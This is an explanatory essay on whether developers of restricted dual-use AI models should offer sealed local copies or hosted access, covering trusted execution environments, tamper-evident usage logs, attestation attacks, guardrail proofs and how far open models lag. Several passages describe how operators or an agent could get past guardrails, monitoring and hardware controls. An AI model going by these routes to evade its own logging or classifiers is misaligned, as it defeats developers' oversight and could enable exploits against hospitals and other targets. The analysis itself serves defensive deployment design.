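A single trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect both the provider's model and the user's data. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) traces this idea to MLCapsule, a 2021 design that ran a provider's model in an isolated area of the user's device. The inputs stayed on the device, and the user couldn't read the model. NVIDIA's protection for Gemini on customers' premises also hides prompts from the infrastructure's operators, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). A bank that runs its own servers therefore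 gets some protection from a rogue administrator.

### A log that exposes changes

A sealed copy's log can use the same chain of hashes as an ordinary local log. In an example simple enough to check by hand, the logging code turns each entry into a three-digit number, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits as the new hash. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

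| Entry | Its number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A tester scans a client's web server | 412 | 0 × 7 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. The tester asks for an exploit against a hospital | 587 | 412 × 7 + 587 = 3,471 | 471 |
| 3. The model drafts a report for the client | 233 | 471 × 7 + 233 = 3,530 | 530 |

Suppose the developer has received the last hash, 530. If the firm deletes the second entry, the hash of the report entry becomes 117, because 412 × 7 + 233 is 3,117. If the firm replaces the hospital request with a harmless one whose number is 590, the last two hashes become 474 and 551. Either way, the log no longer ends in 530. A forger could easily defeat this toy rule by finding a harmless request whose number is also 587. Real logs use hash functions for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

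A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes forgery harder still, because the logging code can sign each entry with a key that the firm can't read. The firm could no longer rewrite an entry and recalculate the later hashes, but it could still delete entries from the end of the log. If it deleted the last of three entries, the first two would still form a valid log, and an auditor would notice the deletion only by knowing the latest hash or the number of entries. Even a copy of the model running in a TEE therefore has to send out one of these from time to time.

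An unbroken chain doesn't prove that the firm recorded every use, but a sealed copy can nearly prove it. The key server should release the key only to software that includes the logging code. That software should write each entry before it delivers the answer, and stop answering if the disk is full or unplugged. The firm then can't use the model without leaving a record, as long as the TEE is secure and the software has no exploitable flaw.

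Flaws in the software are a concern because attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. Jin, Duan and colleagues warn in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) that an AI agent able to run commands inside the protected area might bypass the safeguards there. A penetration-testing agent routinely runs commands and looks for weaknesses, so its tools should run outside that area. Spectro Cloud's PaletteAI Agent Launchpad uses this kind of separation, giving each run of an agent its own small virtual machine and keeping the supervising software and real credentials outside it, according to Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026).

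### Prototypes and their costs

Jin and colleagues built a system that proves a safety filter, or guardrail, was running when an agent produced an answer. A wrapper program inside a TEE contains the guardrail and handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. For each answer, the TEE signs a report with a hash of the wrapper and a hash of the prompt and response. In tests, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times and altered the report and the response 100 times each, and the checks caught every change.

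The protected version took 34% longer on average, and the server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much. That comes to about $1,700 a year, which is small compared with the price of the processors for a large model. The experiment used GPT-5.1 through an ordinary API, so it measured the added time and expense of protecting the wrapper, not the weights.

The guardrail itself, an open model called Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Jin and colleagues insist that proving a guardrail ran does not prove the system is safe. Their guardrail also has to be open source so that strangers can verify it, which lets a malicious operator practise getting past it. The developer of a sealed model wouldn't need to publish its classifiers, since its own key server does the checking. But the firm running the model could still try thousands of disguised prompts on them,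 and if the machine were disconnected, nobody outside the firm would notice.

*OpenPcc* measures how much running the model itself in a TEE slows it down. The prototype ran Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model, on one NVIDIA H100. The median delay before the first word was 6.73% longer than in a similar unprotected service, and the median output speed after that was 3.78% lower. A full attestation took about two seconds, but the result stayed valid for five minutes, so most requests didn't have to wait for it. The prototype protects prompts from the host. The paper leaves support for multi-GPU models to later work.

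Commercial hardware can already run such models. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that B200 and B300 systems protect up to eight GPUs together. Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200s with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, for a total of 1,464 gigabytes. A model the size of GLM-5.2 would therefore fit in one protected server.

| Test | Model and hardware | Cost of protection |
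|---|---|---|
| *OpenPcc* | 8 billion parameters, one H100 | 3.78% lower speed (median) |
| Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion parameters, four B200s | About 1.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, eight B200s | About 3% lower throughput |
| NVIDIA | 397 billion parameters, a B300 system | 1.0% to 7.5% lower throughput |

NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing vendor, so both had reason to hope for small performance losses. But both published their set-ups in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Asad and Grunseid also report losses of 30 to 40% with standard software that hadn't been adjusted for confidential mode, which a small firm could easily end up with. Training in a TEE reduced performance by 10 to 13%, so the firm could probably fine-tune a sealed model on its old reports without a large slowdown. Asad and Grunseid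 assumed the hardware was secure and didn't test models spread over several servers.

In theory, developers could avoid special hardware by computing on data that stays encrypted. *OpenPcc* cites one such system that produces about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take over 40 minutes. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares such methods with trusted execution environments (TEEs) and concludes that TEEs are currently the only practical choice.

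### When the possible attacker owns the building

TEE makers exclude many physical attacks from their security guarantees. This is fairly reasonable for a cloud data centre, where guards keep strangers away from the servers, but a dishonest partner can have unsupervised physical access to the machine for months.

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access. It affects the TEEs of Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP), and SC Media reported that it could also undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs. An attacker who obtains the secret keys that sign attestation reports could make an ordinary computer look like a sealed one, and the developer's key server would then send it the key to the weights. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD said it planned no fix because physical attacks were out of scope, and Intel said its similar position hadn't changed. The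 Hacker News also reported no evidence of real attacks at that time.

Makers fix some flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates released in December 2025 for several series of its EPYC server processors, although that attack also needed physical access and was outside AMD's stated protection. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw in SEV-SNP that a malicious host can exploit with software alone, without physical access, and use to produce false attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

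The key server should refuse machines that lack the latest fixes. The *OpenPcc* prototype accepts some machines whose reports mark their protection as out of date. That may be tolerable when a user risks one prompt, but a developer would risk the whole model. But whenever a chipmaker announced a flaw, a stricter policy would lock out even honest partners until they installed the update.

Sealing is therefore most useful against outsiders who attack an honest partner. A burglar who unplugs and steals the server gets encrypted files, because the key was only in the protected memory. A criminal who gains administrator rights remotely can't simply copy the weights either, unless he can also exploit a flaw like Fabricked. Sealing would probably delay, but not prevent, theft by a partner with skilled engineers and plenty of time. The developer could reduce that risk by having a contractor it trusts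 run the machine in a locked room at the partner's site, but the partner would then have to trust that contractor with its clients' data.

### Expiring licences and inspection visits

Shevlane suggested licence keys that expire, and a TEE lets the developer enforce them more strongly. The software sealed inside it can erase the decrypted weights when the licence runs out. If the site has a connection, the developer could renew the licence daily and cut off a partner that misuses the model within a day by declining to renew. But the partner would also lose the model if the key server failed, so it might ask for a week-long licence.

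At a disconnected site, a courier has to take the TEE's attestation report to the developer and return with a key that only that TEE can use. If the TEE creates new encryption keys every time it starts, as in *OpenPcc*, a power cut would leave the partner without the model until the courier made another trip. The developer could store a spare key in a locked device on site, but the partner would then have physical possession of that device too.

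The software also needs a clock that the firm can't change. If the software relied on the server's date, the firm could extend its licence by setting the date back. The software could instead count its own running time and stop after 720 hours, which is 30 days of continuous use. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes another restriction, a licence that ties weights to one device so that nobody can move them to another. Its authors believe this use of TEEs is new.

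The courier can also check the seals and serial numbers, compare the log with the last known hash, and collect any alerts the classifiers have stored. With monthly visits, the developer would learn of misuse about 15 days late on average, if misuse is spread evenly over the month. Monthly visits to 50 sites would mean 600 trips a year. The courier also wouldn't notice if someone had stolen the weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place. An expired licence has no effect on a copy outside the TEE.

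Between visits, a disconnected site can't warn the developer about misuse, but its classifiers can still block individual requests. The software could also lock itself after several flags. A rule of three flags in ten sessions would lock out about 62% of the frequently flagged testers in the earlier example. Locked-out testers at a connected site could ask the developer to unlock the model the same day, but those at a disconnected site might have to wait for a courier in the middle of a client's test.

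### What partners can buy

Some parts of this design are commercial products, while others exist only as research.

| Control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Releasing the key to encrypted weights after attestation | In commercial use; NVIDIA publishes a reference design |
| A closed model in a TEE on the customer's premises | Google offers Gemini this way |
| A record of use kept at the customer's site | Google offers it; Spectro Cloud has an early preview |
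| A licence for each server | Dell sells one for Gemini |
| Signed proof that a guardrail ran for each answer | A research prototype |
| Tests of secret weights that a customer can verify | A research design |
| Weights that the hardware ties to one device | A research proposal |

Google sells two versions of Google Distributed Cloud, which leave it with different amounts of control. The air-gapped version runs on hardware supplied by Google, while in the connected version Google manages the software on the customer's own hardware (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). Google can therefore keep updating the connected version, where its newest Gemini Flash models were still in preview in April. Google also announced logging of every request to a model, which it says helps customers meet their own audit rules.

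Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* describes the licence as a predictable price per server, so the licence is mainly a way of charging. Spectro Cloud's product works without a network connection and uses technology from the security company Fortanix to attest the processors. The customer controls its own agents and keeps the audit record. To enforce its own classifiers and logging on a sealed dual-use model, a developer would have to combine these products with methods that researchers have so far tried only in prototypes.

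## How the choice depends on the partner, the model and the open alternatives

Hosting a model does little for safety if criminals can download another one that is just as good. They would ignore the hosted model, and its logging would burden only honest partners. The strength of this objection depends on marginal risk, the harm that a decision adds to what is already possible. If thieves steal a penetration-testing firm's copy of a model that finds the same flaws as a free one, they gain almost nothing. Anthropic reasoned this way in June when it disputed the recall of Fable 5.

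Judging each release by its marginal risk can also make a series of releases look safer than it is. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable. If ten successive releases each add 5% to what attackers can do, the total increase is 63%, yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model had changed little. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with the tools people already have, so developers often claim a low marginal risk without having measured it.

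### What governments have decided

In 2024, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence about marginal risk either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the US government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models gaining it. Restrictions work best during that time, because it may be impossible to completely remove an ability once an open model has it.

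The US government still doesn't restrict open models. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that led to a voluntary testing programme that lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before its wider release, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the programme covers only closed models. Officials told AI companies that they might extend it to open ones, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

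The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can recall an open model after release. It makes more sense as a way to compete with China, whose open models are popular with American companies because they are cheap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. In November the administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted the models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

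### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmark results into one score for general ability, so it can't show when a criminal will be able to download a model that writes exploits as well as a restricted one.

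*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports how two open models performed on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. One network has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months, but did worse on the network.

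UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the closed models in these comparisons predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. Open models may take longer to match those. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports this. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to UK AISI, helped test Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which gives an attacker control, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 did finish the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network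 had no defenders.

Newer estimates of how far open models lag differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate that GLM-5.3, then the best open model for cybersecurity, was six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found a much shorter lag using an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared.

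The choice of tests probably explains part of this difference. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag may also grow soon. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the lag could reach nine months for Chinese models, as the United States makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips and American developers get better at blocking distillation. For a developer worried about exploits, six or seven months is probably a better guide than two or three.

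### Weighing the benefit against the harm

A developer can compare hosted access with an ordinary local copy for one partner by estimating five quantities:

- *V* is the extra benefit of local use.
- *p* is the chance that the copy leaks before an equally able open model appears.
- *L* is the number of months until that open model appears.
- *h* is the harm a leak does each month.
- *m* is the harm from misuse by the partner that monitoring would have stopped.

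A leak on the first day does harm for all *L* months, and a leak on the last day does almost none. If the leak is equally likely to happen at any time in between, it does harm for *L*/2 months on average. After that, criminals can download the open model instead, so the leaked copy adds nothing. Local deployment is therefore better when

*V* > *p* × *h* × *L*/2 + *m*

The benefit and the misuse also count only for those *L* months, since the partner could run the open model afterwards too.

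Suppose, using invented numbers, that local use is worth $600,000 a month and that unmonitored misuse does an average of $100,000 of harm a month. The copy has a 0.2% chance of leaking in any month, and a leak would do $100 million of harm a month. If an open equivalent is four months away, *V* is $2.4 million, *p* is 0.8% and *m* is $400,000. The expected harm from a leak is 0.008 × $100 million a month × 2 months, or $1.6 million. The value of local use therefore exceeds the total expected harm by $400,000.

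| Months until an open equivalent | Benefit of local use | Chance of a leak | Expected harm from a leak | Harm from unmonitored misuse | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.2m | 0.4% | $0.4m | $0.2m | Local, by $0.6m |
| 4 | $2.4m | 0.8% | $1.6m | $0.4m | Local, by $0.4m |
| 7 | $4.2m | 1.4% | $4.9m | $0.7m | Hosted, by $1.4m |
| 12 | $7.2m | 2.4% | $14.4m | $1.2m | Hosted, by $8.4m |

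Doubling the wait doubles the benefit and the misuse, but it quadruples the expected harm from a leak, because a leak becomes twice as likely and lasts twice as long. The two choices break even at a wait of five months. UK AISI's range of four to seven months includes that point, so in this example even a careful measurement of the lag wouldn't show which choice is better.

In reality the developer would know much less. Published lags give the age of the closed model that today's open models match, while *L* is the time until an open model matches the developer's model. *V* is the easiest quantity to estimate, because the partner knows roughly what lost clients and delays cost it, though it has a reason to exaggerate. Nobody can now estimate the other three well. Thefts of weights may go unnoticed, which makes *p* hard to estimate. Estimating *m* requires knowing how much misuse the monitoring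 misses and how much it stops. The most uncertain is probably *h*, which depends on who gets the copy and what they do with it.

The formula also treats each partner separately. If 50 partners have copies, the first leak causes most of the harm, so adding up the expected harm for all 50 would count some of it more than once. The formula also assumes that an open model becomes equivalent on a particular day, but K3 could already complete one kind of attack occasionally while failing completely at another.

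Even so, the formula helps a developer see what would change its decision. A sealed copy lowers *p*, at least against outsiders, and an audit lowers *m*. Better open models shorten *L*, but they also reduce *V*, because a partner that must work locally can already run an open model, and a local copy of the restricted model is worth only what it adds over the open one.

### Four partners

For the penetration-testing firm, both kinds of harm are large. A leaked copy could be used to break into networks, and in a firm of four people nobody may be checking how the others use it. A local copy of the restricted model would keep clients' secrets on the firm's own machines, but so would an open model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-development tasks. The firm could run a model like that for clients who forbid outside storage, and use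 the restricted model through hosted access for everyone else. It would find fewer flaws for the clients who forbid outside storage, and it should tell them so before they choose.

A large bank has better security staff, so both *p* and *m* should be lower. But it also gains little from a local copy of a restricted model, now that Anthropic and OpenAI offer designs that leave the logs with the customer. The bank can use hosted access to look for flaws in its own software, and much of its other work doesn't need a restricted model. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of financial research, and that an NVIDIA model can transcribe customers' calls on a single processor inside the bank. One benchmark is weak evidence for replacing a model across a whole business. A bank that runs a Chinese model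 might also have to announce it if the US government adopts the disclosure rule.

A laboratory on a disconnected network can't use an outside host, so its real alternative to a local copy of a restricted model is an open model. The restricted copy's value depends on how much the laboratory benefits from a lead of a few months, and that lead disappears unless somebody keeps delivering new versions. The o3 model delivered to Los Alamos in May 2025 scores 147.3 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download from January 2026, scores 148.2. The difference is well within the margin of error. These scores suggest that after about eight months the laboratory could have got similar general ability from a free download, and also that a leak of its o3 copy would now do little harm. A restricted local copy makes sense for a guarded site with regular deliveries. A laboratory that expects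 one delivery a year should probably choose an open model, unless it needs an ability that open models still lack.

The biotechnology company mainly worries that somebody will see its unpublished sequences before it files a patent. If it wants a general model that can also explain how to make a virus more dangerous, *h* could be so large that even a tiny chance of a leak outweighs the company's benefit. Hosted access with customer-held logs is then the better choice, even though the provider's machines still process the sequences. If the company doesn't work on viruses, the developer could supply a local model trained without that information. The cyber estimates are not a sound basis for predicting how soon an open model will match a restricted one in biology, and UK AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions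 more often than American models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

### Biological design models

Much of the company's work may not need a general model. Biological design models learn from protein, DNA or RNA sequences, and scientists use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose a new one. NTIA cites Evo, which handles all three, and says some design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 300 million parameters takes up about 600 megabytes, so it fits easily on a laptop. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a thousand times as much space.

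Many of these models are already open, and for those the comparison clearly favors local deployment. Anyone can download the same file, so giving the company a copy adds no risk of the model leaking. The company keeps its sequences in the building and needs no expensive hardware. Monitoring would stop little misuse, since a dishonest scientist could get the model elsewhere.

A developer with a new and more dangerous design model could still offer managed access, which means verifying scientists' identities and then either hosting the model for them or letting them download it. Tse and colleagues list controlled download for approved users among the options for general models, and say that it keeps many of the benefits of openness. Downloading a design model would also let the biotechnology company keep its sequences to itself. But a small file is very hard to guard. A transfer limit of 100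 kilobytes per second would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model for months, but a thief could copy 600 megabytes in 100 minutes. An approved scientist could also carry the file out on a memory stick.

Small models can also fall outside government rules. The 2023 presidential order that led to NTIA's report defined dual-use models partly by size, with a threshold of tens of billions of parameters. NTIA pointed out that Evo met most of the other requirements and the smaller design tools fell far below the threshold.

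Restricting these models would make published results harder to repeat, and Tse and colleagues note that open releases let less well-funded researchers build on existing work. Under managed access, a university group in a poor country might have to wait for a review that a large drug company would pass quickly. A developer could reduce these problems by promising quick decisions and keeping old versions available, but many design models come from academic groups with no money to run a service.

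Filtering the training data would avoid some of these problems. Bengio and colleagues report emerging evidence that filtering works better against complex harms, such as weapons development, than against simple ones, such as offensive text, but they were writing about general models. A small design model takes little compute to train further, so an outsider who has the filtered-out virus sequences could add them.

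Cyber and biology also differ because an exploit is ready to use, while a dangerous sequence is harmless until somebody makes the molecule. Tse and colleagues give the example of requiring companies that make DNA to check their orders, and NTIA says that restrictions on physical materials may be justified. Such checks work wherever the model runs, even for copies that nobody can recall. For design models that are already open, they probably offer more protection than anything the developer can still do.

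### Who gets to defend themselves

Under hosted access, the developer decides which defenders get the best tools. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter arguing that closed models leave "critical technology in the hands of a few providers", create single points of failure and can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The software company GitLab (2026) gave more practical reasons for signing a letter supporting open weights: customers can choose where a model runs, even on a disconnected network, and keep control of their code. GitLab sells a platform that works with many companies' models, so it benefits when customers have more choice.

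The complaint about fairness doesn't depend on these companies' motives. A small hospital left off a developer's first list of partners did nothing wrong, and criminals may attack it because its defences are weak. Independent researchers who find flaws for a living can't apply for OpenAI's most permissive tier. A rejected applicant can usually appeal only to the company that rejected it.

Wide release would solve this problem, but it would also give the tool to attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports two opposing views. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, whose team used GLM-5.2 during the July break-in, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware group can.

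An experiment Epoch AI published in October gives Papadatos some support. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to write working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that installed every update on the day it arrived would still have been exposed before then. Only Firefox's developers could shorten that delay.

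UK AISI argues for restriction because open models lag the strongest closed ones, which gives defenders with access a few months to prepare before attackers can download something similar. This is a good argument for hosting, but it worsens the unfairness to defenders without access, who get a comparable model only when criminals do and so have no time to prepare. A developer that restricts a model for this reason should admit more defenders as the months pass, starting with those that would suffer most from an attack. For organisations too small to pass its checks, it can scan their software itself or have a vetted security firm do so.

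Some approaches restrict access at first and open it later. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. This gave some defenders a head start, though Z.ai chose which ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American developers release capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each one has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the law would protect the developers from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security.

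The institute admits that few models are suitable, since they have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and still be safe to publish. The formula suggests that a developer could release one once an open equivalent exists, because *L* is then zero and publishing the weights adds little risk from the model's existing abilities. But a release at that point comes too late to help the defenders who were excluded while the model was ahead.
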